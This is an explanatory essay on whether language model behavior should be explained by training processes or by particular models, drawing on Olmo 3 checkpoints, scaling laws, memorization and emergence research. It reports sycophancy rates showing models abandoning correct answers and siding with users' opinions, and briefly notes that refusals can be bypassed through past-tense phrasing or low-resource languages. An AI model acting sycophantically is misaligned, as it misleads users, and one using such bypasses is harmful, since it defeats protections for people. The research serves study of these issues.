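# Explaining language model behavior by training process or by particular model

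## How language models are trained, versioned and tested

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. To learn how a model behaves, such as whether it flatters its users or how readily it takes risks, researchers give it many prompts and tally its answers, much as a psychologist tests a human subject. This study of language models' behavior and dispositions through tests and experiments is called model psychology.

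Most findings about language model behavior describe one model, and developers soon replace their models with new ones. Researchers therefore disagree about what they should try to explain. Some want laws of training that relate a behavior to the data, the objective, the size of the model and the amount of each kind of training. They see any single model as one sample of what its training produces. Others think researchers should study the finished model, through its internal mechanisms or the character it plays in conversation. The dispute depends on how developers make models, and the Olmo 3 models, whose development is unusually well documented, illustrate most of the relevant details.

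### From random weights to a base model

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, released Olmo 3 together with its training data, its code and copies of the models saved during training, all of which most developers keep private. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage of training. The models come in two sizes, with about 7 billion and 32 billion weights. Weights are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and together they determine every probability it computes.

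Training starts from random weights, and a network in that state predicts nothing useful. Pretraining improves it through one exercise, repeated on a vast scale: guess the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, uses the words "I like my coffee with cream and" as an example. A good model gives "sugar" a high probability and a bad one does not. The size of the error is the loss:

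loss = −log p(next token | text so far)

With natural logarithms, a model's loss on the token "sugar" is 0.69 if it gave that token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. After each batch of text, an algorithm shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the average loss. Pretraining for the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 ran through 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and computer code in batches of about 4 million tokens, so the weights changed well over a million times.

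The starting weights and the order of the training texts are chosen at random. A number called the seed fixes these choices, so two runs with the same recipe but different seeds produce different models. Few developers repeat a large run to see how much the models differ. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of making one 32-billion-weight model at about $2.75 million, for 56 days on 1,024 processors. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained Google's much smaller BERT model 25 times with different seeds. The original BERT scored within the range of the 25 copies on most tasks, but it beat them all on one task and did worse than they did on a reading-comprehension test. Small differences in the training setup may explain part of this, but someone with only the original could not have known that these two scores were unusual.

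After pretraining, Ai2 gave the 7-billion-weight model mid-training on a further 100 billion tokens richer in mathematics, code and question answering, and then trained it on 50 billion tokens with many long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text and is not yet an assistant. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions. When Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested base models for flattery in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, they had to filter out responses that continued with more questions. Ai2's base model has nonetheless already seen a good deal of assistant-like text, because Ai2 deliberately mixed instructions and worked reasoning into mid-training to prepare for the later stages.

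### From base model to assistant

Post-training covers everything that turns a base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to predict the next token on a curated set of prompts with good responses.

Preference training comes next. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives any response a score. The language model then writes new responses, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and adjusts the weights directly, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

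Ai2 used DPO, mostly with preferences that did not come from people. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that 125,000 of the pairs combined a response from a strong model, Qwen3-32B, with one from a much weaker model in the same family, Qwen3-0.6B. The strong model's response was always the chosen one. For another 125,000 pairs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 picked the chosen and rejected responses from those of 23 models. A further 10,000 pairs covered longer conversations.

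The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. For example, the model attempts a mathematics problem, a program checks the result, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to correct attempts. This stage produces Olmo 3 Instruct, the conversational assistant. Ai2 made two other kinds of model from the same base. Olmo 3 Think went through its own SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning and writes out its reasoning before it answers, while Olmo 3 RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. All three share the base model's training on trillions of tokens and differ only in post-training.

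### Checkpoints, versions, families and suites

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at some point in training. Ai2 published many from pretraining and one from the end of each later stage, so anyone can test the 7-billion-weight assistant as it was after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. This is uncommon even among developers who release their final weights. *Represented but misread* (2026) examines six open-weight base models, and the developers had released a checkpoint after every stage of post-training for only three of them.

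A model version is a set of weights released under one name and date. Ai2 announced Olmo 3 on 20 November 2025 and introduced Olmo 3.1 in an update on 12 December. It made the new version of the larger Think model by continuing the best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days. The training recipe stayed the same, but the weights changed, so a test result from November may not hold for the December version. When a company offers a model only through its own servers, it eventually retires the old version, and outsiders can no longer repeat their tests on it. Olmo's weights are free to download, so its old versions remain available.

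All the models under the Olmo 3 name make up a family. A model suite is defined more strictly, as a set of openly released models that share one recipe apart from chosen differences, usually size, so that researchers can trace a difference in behavior to its source. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) names Pythia, from 2023, as one of the most widely used suites. The Olmicro suite, which Ai2 released on 30 November 2026, consists of five base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights.

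### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Tests of language models measure capabilities and dispositions. A capability is something a model can do, such as solve an equation or recall a fact. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many prompts, such as agreeing with the user. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes the same distinction but calls dispositions "propensities".

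Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the difference a mathematical form. In the standard theory of testing, the chance of success on a task depends on ability θ and difficulty b:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ is a curve that climbs from 0 to 1, and a sets how steeply. More ability never hurts. For a disposition they use a hill instead:

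P(success) = C · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only when θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u (the constant C scales the curve so that its peak is 1). Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one takes the 1% chance, though both may be able to do the arithmetic. Sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy, follows the same pattern, since a model that never accepts a correction is also a poor assistant.

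Most published measurements of dispositions are simpler than this and report a single rate. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues object that such a rate depends on the mix of situations in the test and can reflect a lack of ability rather than a tendency. A sycophancy test by Blank and colleagues handles the second problem well and illustrates the first.

Suppose a multiple-choice question asks which vitamin prevents scurvy, and the model picks the right option. The user then replies, "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." If the model now switches to a wrong option, the item counts as sycophantic. Blank and colleagues put 1,000 factual questions to each model and followed each with 11 different challenges, from a mild "Are you sure?" to an appeal to a textbook. The sycophancy rate is then

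rate = (correct answers abandoned) / (1,000 × 11)

The study used only questions that all 49 of its models and checkpoints had answered correctly at first, so that differences in ability would not affect the measurement. This skews the set toward easy facts, and the rate may not hold for questions on which a model has weaker grounds for its answer.

The table shows their results for the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 Instruct alongside those from a different test, which Yang and colleagues ran on the same line of checkpoints. In the second test, the user describes their background and beliefs and asks which of two positions the model supports. A score of 50% would be neutral.

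| Checkpoint | Abandons a correct answer when challenged | Same, when the user names a wrong option | Sides with the user's opinion | Accuracy on the full question set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | not tested | not tested | 71.6% | not tested |
| After SFT | 12.5% | 97.5% | 79.6% | 56.3% |
| After DPO | 31.6% | 96.7% | 81.8% | 57.5% |
| Final | 33.0% | 94.5% | 93.5% | 58.0% |

Between SFT and the final version, the model became well over twice as likely to abandon correct answers, while its accuracy rose by less than two points. A disposition can therefore change a lot while the matching capability barely changes. This result depends on how the challenge is worded, though. When the challenge names a particular wrong option ("No, the answer is B"), as in the third column, the model gives way almost every time at every stage, and slightly less often at the end than at the beginning. Blank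 and colleagues note that the ranking of models mostly stays the same under this change of wording, but the ranking of these three checkpoints does not.

### Behavior as a function of training

The matters so far fit into one expression:

B = f(A, N, D, O, K, s, x)

B is the probability that a model shows a given behavior. It depends on the architecture A, the size N, the data D, the objective O (such as predicting the next token or favoring the chosen response), the number of training steps K, the seed s and the prompt x. D, O and K have a separate value for each stage of training. A, N, D, O and K together make up the training regime R, so B = f(R, s, x).

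"Olmo 3 7B Instruct abandons 33% of its correct answers when challenged" is a statement about one model. It holds R and s at the values that produced that model's weights and averages f over the prompts of one test. "Model M agrees with users 70% of the time" has the same form, and the base model's 71.6% in the table is a real example. Such a figure can be exact and easy to obtain, but it doesn't show which entry in R is responsible or what another seed would have produced. A released model is also not quite a random draw from its regime. Ai2, for example, ran its post-training stages several times with different settings and kept the best results.

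A statement about training compares two regimes. Change one entry in R, call the result R′, and average over seeds as well as prompts:

Δ = mean of f(R′, s, x) − mean of f(R, s, x)

Sellam and colleagues recommend comparisons of this kind, in pairs where possible, so that each model with the change is matched with one from the same seed without it. They describe this as a step from the artifact, a particular trained model, to the procedure that created it. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that averaging across seeds treats whatever is peculiar to one seed as noise, when it could be part of what needs explaining.

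Blank and colleagues give an example of the second kind of statement, "more training of kind T raises agreement by so much". They started from the SFT checkpoint, where the rate was 12.5%, and ran DPO on random samples of the Qwen pairs. The rate rose to 14.3% with 10,000 pairs, 27.3% with 50,000 and 33.0% with 100,000. The first 50,000 pairs added about 15 percentage points and the next 50,000 about 6. If a regularity like this holds for any model the regime produces, it is a process-level law.

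The margins of error on these rates, about one point, reflect the number of test items but not variation between seeds. The data also matter as much as the amount of training. Tülu 3, an Ai2 assistant built on Meta's Llama 3.1, also went through DPO, with pairs that a GPT judge had picked from many models' responses, and its sycophancy rate fell from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues repeated that stage with Qwen pairs like Olmo's, the rate rose to 27.0%. The claim "DPO makes models sycophantic" is therefore false as stated and would have to specify the data to be true.

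A claim about one model is secure for as long as someone can run that model, but it applies to no other. A claim about training could cover models that nobody has built yet, but it takes many training runs to establish and may fail outside the training setups that researchers have tried. Which kind of claim can support a lasting science is an open question.

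## The case for theories about training

The fullest argument for stating laws over training is *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, a position paper that Biderman and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. The title refers to film crews leaving problems from the shoot for editors to correct. Biderman and colleagues see the same habit among AI developers, who train a model on lightly curated data, find behavior they dislike, and then train it away or filter it out without asking how it arose. For example, when OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied but didn't change the model's underlying bias.

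Much research on finished models is about why a model gave a certain output to a certain input. Biderman and colleagues grant that the answer can be useful, for instance to a company checking its product, but they think a science should instead explain why the model developed the behavior.

### The argument step by step

Their reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model is a snapshot of a process that data, objective, architecture and optimization shape over time.
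2. A correct account of that process applies to every model the process produces.
3. An account of one set of weights applies to that set alone.
4. Therefore a general explanation of model behavior has to be an account of the process.

They value generality because they judge AI research by the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's criteria for a good theory. One of these is scope, which means that a theory should apply beyond the observations that prompted it.

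The argument depends mainly on premise 2, since nobody disputes that training makes models what they are. Premise 2 is useful only if training has regularities to find. In the notation B = f(R, s, x), an account of the regime R is informative about a particular model only if the seed s makes little difference. If two runs that differed only in seed ended up with opposite dispositions half the time, even the best possible account of the process would predict a model's disposition no better than a coin toss. Biderman and colleagues themselves cite evidence of something similar. When a model is only just able to acquire an ability, runs with different seeds fall into separate clusters that generalize differently.

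Premise 3 is true, but it is too narrow to support the conclusion, because researchers can also reach general descriptions by comparing many finished models. Anatomists similarly learned that hearts pump blood in one species after another long before anyone knew how an embryo forms a heart. Biderman and colleagues cite a comparison of language models that found the same high-level mechanisms across model sizes and checkpoints, even though the individual neurons involved kept changing.

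The argument is stronger when the aim is to explain the facts in such descriptions. Some networks contain neurons that respond to only one class of input, and researchers once hoped these would reveal how the networks work. Later studies found that such neurons hurt performance and are left over from early training, much like vestigial organs in evolution. Someone with only the finished network could have measured the harm but not discovered where the neurons came from.

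Trott, a cognitive scientist, also sees training as central to what language models are but draws a weaker conclusion. Trott argues that explanations should take account of how a model got its weights, but that the field is too young to be confident about any one level of explanation.

### Predict, intervene, design

Biderman and colleagues propose to measure progress by three abilities, each harder than the one before. The first is to predict a property of a model from its training setup, ideally before the run begins. Developers already do this for the loss, with formulas fitted to smaller runs, but researchers rarely attempt it for behavior. Biderman and colleagues contrast this with Darwin, who in 1862 examined an orchid from Madagascar with a nectar spur nearly 30 centimeters long and predicted that a moth with a proboscis of matching length must live there. Naturalists found the moth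 more than four decades later.

The second ability is to notice during training that a model is developing undesirable behavior and correct it. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced the model suite of that name, describes an experiment that comes close to showing this. The researchers, again led by Biderman, repeated the last 21 billion tokens of pretraining, or 7% of the total, for models of four sizes. They used the same texts in the same order but changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones. On a test that asks which pronoun goes with an occupation, models of every size made fewer stereotyped choices than the originals. The largest, with 6.9 billion weights, went from favoring the stereotype to favoring its opposite. Because only the pronouns differed, the experiment isolates the effect of a single feature of the data. However, the researchers were rerunning part of a finished training run,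 so they did not have to spot the problem while training was under way.

The third ability is design: choosing the properties first and then building a training procedure that reliably produces them. Suppose a developer wants an image generator to draw women in each profession as often as they appear in US labor statistics. Matching those proportions in the training images is not enough, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that works.

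They add that these abilities are signs of understanding, not understanding itself. A developer could fit a curve to past runs, or try thousands of configurations until one worked, without knowing why. An earlier abstract of *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, on the conference website, called the three steps a "hierarchy of scientific maturity" that ends in procedures that "guarantee desired properties". The published abstract claims only that those properties would be produced "more reliably", although the paper's conclusion still refers to guarantees. The cautious wording fits the argument better, because a guarantee would have to hold for every run and a law that averages over seeds describes only what usually happens.

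### Choosing what counts as noise

Any law about training leaves something out, and Biderman and colleagues want researchers to decide openly what to omit. This applies to more than random seeds. For example, some methods for finding which training examples are most responsible for a behavior estimate what would happen if the developer reshuffled the data and trained again. Others keep the actual run fixed and estimate how much each example affected this particular model. The results differ because texts that come late in training have more influence, and reshuffling averages out that advantage. Either effect is reasonable to study, but Biderman and colleagues find that studies often confuse the two.

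Language is another example. Many models are trained on data that is at least 90% English, and researchers still present findings about them as facts about language models in general. But models trained in exactly the same way learn some languages more easily than others.

Open choices of this kind help researchers avoid mistaking a chance result for a general law. But they also let a theorist dismiss an awkward result by labeling anything that varies between runs as noise.

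### A prediction about memorization

The best example in *Pythia* of the science Biderman and colleagues want concerns memorization, in which a model reproduces passages of its training data word for word. They began with the hypothesis that a model memorizes more of the passages it sees late in training, because it works new information into its overall representation of text gradually and has had less time to do this with those passages.

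To test the idea, the researchers gave the model the first 32 tokens of a training passage and counted the passage as memorized if the model produced the next 32 exactly. The memorized passages were spread evenly over training. Their number per batch fitted a Poisson distribution, which describes random events that occur at a constant rate. The researchers concluded that the order of the data had little effect on memorization, and that developers could not protect a sensitive text by moving it to the beginning or the end.

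Lesci and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, also studied the Pythia models but used a different measure. They estimated how much a model's predictions of a batch improved because it had trained on that batch, and then followed this gain through later checkpoints. By the end of training, the models retained the final batches best, as the original hypothesis had predicted. Lesci and colleagues therefore gave the opposite advice: developers should use earlier batches for texts they do not want memorized.

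Biderman and colleagues think a science should proceed this way. The researchers stated a hypothesis in advance on causal grounds, and when the result was null, others refined the method instead of dropping the question. But the new method changed the meaning of "memorized" from exact reproduction to a gain in prediction, so the second result does not simply overturn the first. Lesci and colleagues also found that the immediate gain from a batch was larger early in training than late, and that the smallest model, with 70 million weights, showed no lasting memorization.

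*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that a Pythia model could already reproduce more than 80% of the memorized material by step 10,000, about 7% of the way through training. How late a passage appears in training can therefore explain only part of why it is memorized. Biderman and colleagues acknowledge that no theory yet combines the factors involved, and that nobody can reliably predict which passages a large model will memorize.

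### Precedents in neuroscience

The neuroscientists Lillicrap and Kording had already given a different reason to study learning instead of its results. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), they observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, while the trained network consists of millions of weights. They understand the code well enough to teach it to students, but inspecting every weight does not tell them how the network distinguishes a cat from a dog.

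Biderman and colleagues prefer accounts of training for their generality, while Lillicrap and Kording prefer them for their brevity. A player who follows three rules will never lose at tic-tac-toe, but nobody has reduced strong play at Go to a short list of rules. Lillicrap and Kording expect that any system that copes with the real world will be similarly hard to summarize, because most of its knowledge consists of particular facts, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. They conclude that neuroscientists should ask how the brain learns to work, though they allow that someone may yet find a compact description of trained networks.

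In the same year, Richards and colleagues, including Lillicrap and Kording, made this into a research program in *A deep learning framework for neuroscience*. They proposed to explain brain circuits by their architecture, objective and learning rule. *Beyond the reducing valve*, a 2026 paper on altered states of consciousness, lists training data as a fourth component of the program. It also cites a large comparison in which networks with quite different architectures and objectives predicted the brain's visual representations about equally well. Neuroscientists therefore cannot safely infer a finished system's training from the system itself, but a language model's developer doesn't have to, because they chose the training.

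The argument from compactness applies only partly to language models. Their training code is short, but their data are not, and the data can decide the outcome, as Blank and colleagues showed by swapping preference pairs in Tülu 3. A useful theory of training would need a short description of whatever matters in the data, but Lillicrap and Kording classify the data as incompressible.

### Deriving errors from the training task

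A researcher can understand every line of the training code and still not know how the model will behave. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) showed how to predict behavior from training in a limited case. Autoregression means predicting each word from the words before it. They reasoned that models trained on this task would carry traces of it into other tasks, much as people have back pain partly because the human spine evolved in animals that walked on four legs. They call the approach teleological, from the Greek word for goal.

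Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further on in the alphabet. To decode a message, a model has to find the most probable output given the input. By Bayes' rule,

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right is how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second is how common the answer is as a piece of text. Only one answer fits a coded message exactly, so the first factor would be enough to identify it if the network's estimates were perfect. They never are, so several candidates keep some probability, and the second factor favors the one that reads most like ordinary text.

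McCoy and colleagues predicted from the way language models are trained that they would do better when the right answer is a likely sentence, even if likelihood is irrelevant to the task. They also predicted better results on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones, because models see fewer examples of rare tasks and learn those tasks less well. They expected the probability of the input to matter too, but less.

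GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to five models in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* and found the same tendencies on most tasks. GPT-4 got at least half the messages right with each of the three most common shifts on the internet (1, 3 and 13) and fewer than 3% with any other shift. Its errors also fitted the derivation. When a message said that names "were chanted for security reasons", GPT-4 decoded the verb as "changed".

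This is a real prediction from a fact about training, and because it is comparative, it is more durable than the figures. McCoy and colleagues claim that unlikely sentences are harder for language models to decode than likely ones, not that they are impossible to decode. They warn that their results may not carry over exactly to other versions of the same models. But they only compare tasks given to the same model, not models with different training, so the experiments don't show that next-word prediction in particular causes the difference. They also say that any system that models the distribution of text would probably favor likely answers.

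OpenAI's o1 allowed a test closer to that kind, because OpenAI had trained it by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step, an objective that differed from that of earlier models. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The difference in accuracy between common and rare tasks largely disappeared, but it came back when they made the tasks harder. For instance, o1 sorted words into alphabetical order better than into reverse order once all the words began with the same letter. Some of the difference also showed up in token use instead of accuracy. The model formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost perfectly, but it used far more tokens than for first letters.

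McCoy and colleagues take this as support for their approach, since o1 had probably gone through both kinds of training and showed the effects of both. The support is modest because they had written that the new objective might weaken the old tendencies or leave them in place, so either result would have been compatible with the theory. They could not have predicted how much of each effect would remain, partly because OpenAI had not published the details of o1's training.

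A later experiment shows a limit of deriving a model's behavior from its training task alone. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave three small models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families strings of random letters and asked which shift had produced them. Random letters contain no evidence for any shift, so the answers reflect the model's prior preferences. All three models clearly favored some shifts over others, but each had its own pattern. Next-word prediction gives a reason to expect such preferences in every model, but a theory would need to include more of the training regime, or the random seed, to explain why the patterns differ.

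### Four opposing views

One of the four objections Biderman and colleagues address is that engineering is enough, because developers experiment, measure and fix, and their models keep improving. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes this view in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), an essay written after an OpenAI model had solved a famous open problem in mathematics. Bubeck finds it more productive to discuss what models can do than to qualify their successes with explanations. Biderman and colleagues answer that engineering without theory cannot anticipate failures, and that success at one scale is a poor guide to the next.

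Their answer does not show that developers need a theory to build more capable models, and the record suggests that they do not. It is more convincing as an argument that they need one to predict how a model will behave. Bubeck dismisses a critical Apple study of reasoning models, arguing that its result came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. If that is right, training explains the result, and someone who understood the quirk could have predicted which models would show it.

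Other critics hold that neural networks are too complex, or their training too random, for any theory. A few regularities are enough to refute this claim, and the loss follows one closely enough for developers to use it in planning. Biderman and colleagues also point to thermodynamics, which describes random processes by their statistics. Lillicrap and Kording reject a similar analogy for the brain because brain cells, unlike the atoms of a gas, are not interchangeable. Training runs that differ only in seed are interchangeable by design, so the analogy suits a theory of training better than a theory of trained networks. But the successes so far concern loss, memorization and the order in which models learn simple patterns, and they don't show whether dispositions such as sycophancy are as regular.

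The weakest of the four replies is to those who expect AI systems to generate the hypotheses and run the experiments, and who think people need not understand the results as long as the models get better. Biderman and colleagues object that a research process nobody understands yields neither predictive theories nor principled control. That does not follow, because an opaque system might predict the outcome of training very well, and an automated researcher might also produce theories that people can read and check. This leaves only the objection that prediction alone is not understanding, which concerns the aim of science rather than what automation can achieve.

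Finally, some people who work on safety object that they cannot wait for a theory while companies are releasing models. Biderman and colleagues largely agree. They want a science of training to supplement today's safeguards, and they point out that users can get around a model's refusals by putting a request in the past tense or in a language with little training data, and that further training on harmless text can undo the safeguards. They go too far in calling such failures a direct result of the habit of fixing models after training. That claim would require evidence that models with safety designed into their training from the start fail less often under the same attacks. Their reply still supports funding both kinds of work, because safeguards that fail this easily give developers a reason to look for something better.

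## Scaling laws as a pattern for theories of behavior

Developers forecast a model's loss with scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a measured quantity to the number of weights, the amount of training data, or the compute (the total number of calculations in training). Biderman and colleagues want to forecast other properties the same way, by measuring a property in small models and then predicting its value in a larger one.

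### Predicting the loss

The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who fitted it to the results of more than 400 training runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. (In the earlier expression for behavior, D stood for the data themselves.) The term A/N^a is the error due to the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the error due to limited data. The exponents a and b determine how fast these errors shrink. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because nobody can predict every next word. The constants E, A, B, a and b get their values only from fitting the formula to actual runs.

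Hoffmann and colleagues went on to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 20 tokens per weight, or 1.4 trillion tokens. With the constants that Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later published, the predicted loss is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/(7 × 10^10)^0.3478 + 2085.43/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.3658
= 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 ≈ 1.97

A loss of 1.97 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%. According to the formula, unlimited size and data would lower the loss by only another 0.16.

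### How far to trust a fit

These constants come from a refit by Besiroglu and colleagues. They did not have the data from the 2022 study, so they worked out the size, compute and loss of 240 models from the positions and colors of dots in a published chart. Fitting the same formula to these points raised B from about 411 to 2,085 and b from 0.285 to 0.366.

At Chinchilla's size the two versions give similar losses, 1.92 and 1.97. They differ much more on the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between size and data. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per weight and the new ones about 20. The lower figure is consistent with two other methods in the 2022 study and with the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used to train Chinchilla.

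The original fit had gone wrong for two reasons. The published paper rounded b to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The program searching for the best constants also stopped too early, because it averaged the runs' errors instead of adding them. Stopping early also made the margin of error implausibly narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that the ideal model size grows as compute raised to a power between 0.454 and 0.455, a precision that would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the exercise with better data extraction and got an interval more than forty times as wide. It also confirmed the original study's main finding, that developers should increase model size and data at the same rate.

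That finding survived because several methods supported it. The reported margin of error, by contrast, gave no warning that the constants were wrong.

A correct search would not remove all the uncertainty, since very different constants can fit the same runs about equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of runs and looked for constants that fit at least as well as those from the standard procedure. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data, the predicted compute needed to reach a given loss differed among the alternatives by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Some of this spread arises because the standard procedure searches poorly. But in an artificial dataset, two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed by a factor of 75.

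### Adapting the formula to a disposition

A sycophancy rate differs from a loss in ways that affect the formula. It cannot go below 0 or above 1, so a straight line through a few rates will eventually predict something impossible. Statisticians avoid this by working with log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Rates of 50%, 90% and 99% have log-odds of 0, 2.2 and 4.6, respectively. Any log-odds value converts back to a rate between 0 and 1.

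A disposition also need not fall steadily as models grow. Pretraining lowers the loss directly but affects agreement with users only as a side effect, so the rate of agreement could rise, level off or reverse. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) offers a formula for such cases that smoothly joins several power laws, but it has more constants than a single power law, so fitting it requires more models.

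Finally, post-training needs a variable of its own. The three Olmo 3 checkpoints after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning have the same size and the same pretraining data, so a formula in N and D alone would give them all the same sycophancy rate. The simplest alternative is

log-odds of p = c₀ + c₁ · log₁₀ N + c₂ · T

where T is the amount of post-training, such as the number of preference pairs.

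Suppose a developer trains three models with the same recipe, including post-training, and measures how often each sides with the user.

| Weights (invented example) | Agreement rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 50% | 0.00 |
| 1 billion | 70% | 0.85 |
| 10 billion | 85% | 1.73 |
| 100 billion (forecast) | 93% | 2.60 |

The best straight line through the three log-odds is −0.01 + 0.87 × log₁₀(N / 100 million), which gives log-odds of 2.60, or 93%, for a model with 100 billion weights. A line through the raw percentages would give 103%.

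If each rate came from 200 prompts, sampling error alone would allow a forecast anywhere from about 88% to 96%, even if the trend stays straight. If the developer also gave the fourth model four times as many preference pairs, the fit could not predict the effect of the extra pairs, because T was the same for all three small models. Estimating c₂ requires models of the same size with different amounts of post-training.

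### Pooling public models

Most open model families come in only three to five sizes, too few for a reliable curve. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, therefore combined 77 public base models from 21 families. Families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, so the researchers could not simply plot every model's score against its compute. Instead they assumed that each model has a few underlying abilities, S, which determine its results on all tasks:

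S = θ · log C + ν
log-odds of an error on a task = β · S + α

C is the training compute. Each family has its own θ and ν, while β and α depend on the task and are the same for every family.

To estimate S, Ruan and colleagues collected the models' scores on eight common benchmarks and looked for the combinations of scores that best captured the differences between models. Three combinations accounted for about 97% of the variation. One of them, roughly a measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%, and the other two mostly reflected reasoning and programming.

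The researchers fitted their curves to 47 weaker models and accurately forecast the results of 30 stronger ones, including on tasks that others had considered unpredictable. They published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, where the predictions were again accurate. Scores from weaker models also predicted how GPT-4 would perform as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps.

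This is good evidence that abilities vary together across very different training regimes. But S comes from tests of finished models, and everything specific to a family's training is represented only by θ and ν. The researchers fit these afterwards instead of deriving them from the data or the objective. A developer could therefore use the method to forecast an ability, but not to learn which data would produce it.

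Dispositions are also hard to forecast this way, because the eight benchmarks mostly measure capabilities. Two assistants with equal scores but different preference data would get the same forecast for sycophancy. Blank and colleagues swapped preference pairs in Tülu 3, and their results suggest that such a forecast could be badly wrong.

### Whether sudden jumps come from the metric

Some abilities seem to appear without warning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

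*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that most such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model adds two numbers whose sum has five digits, and it gets each digit right with probability p. If errors are independent, the chance that all five digits are right is p⁵. As p rises from 0.6 to 0.8 to 0.95, this chance goes from 8% to 33% to 77%, while the average number of wrong digits falls from 2 to 1 to 0.25. The model improves steadily, but an all-or-nothing score makes the ability seem to appear late and suddenly.

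Their evidence fits this account. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong digits, the jumps disappeared. When they added more test questions, even the small models did better than chance.

Other jumps remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that scores on two sets of exam questions began to improve suddenly once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level, and that two continuous metrics showed the same turning point. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) attributes some jumps to chance, because models of the same size can succeed or fail depending on the random seed. A review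 from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that the choice of metric explains only some of the reported cases.

Even where a smooth metric exists, it may not help a forecaster. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that people often care about the all-or-nothing result. A bank transfer with one wrong digit, for example, is still a failure. The paper adds that researchers may identify the smooth metric only after they have seen the jump. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identifies another complication for multiple-choice tests, where the result also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 40% will choose it if the other three options have 20% each, but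 not if one of them has 50%.

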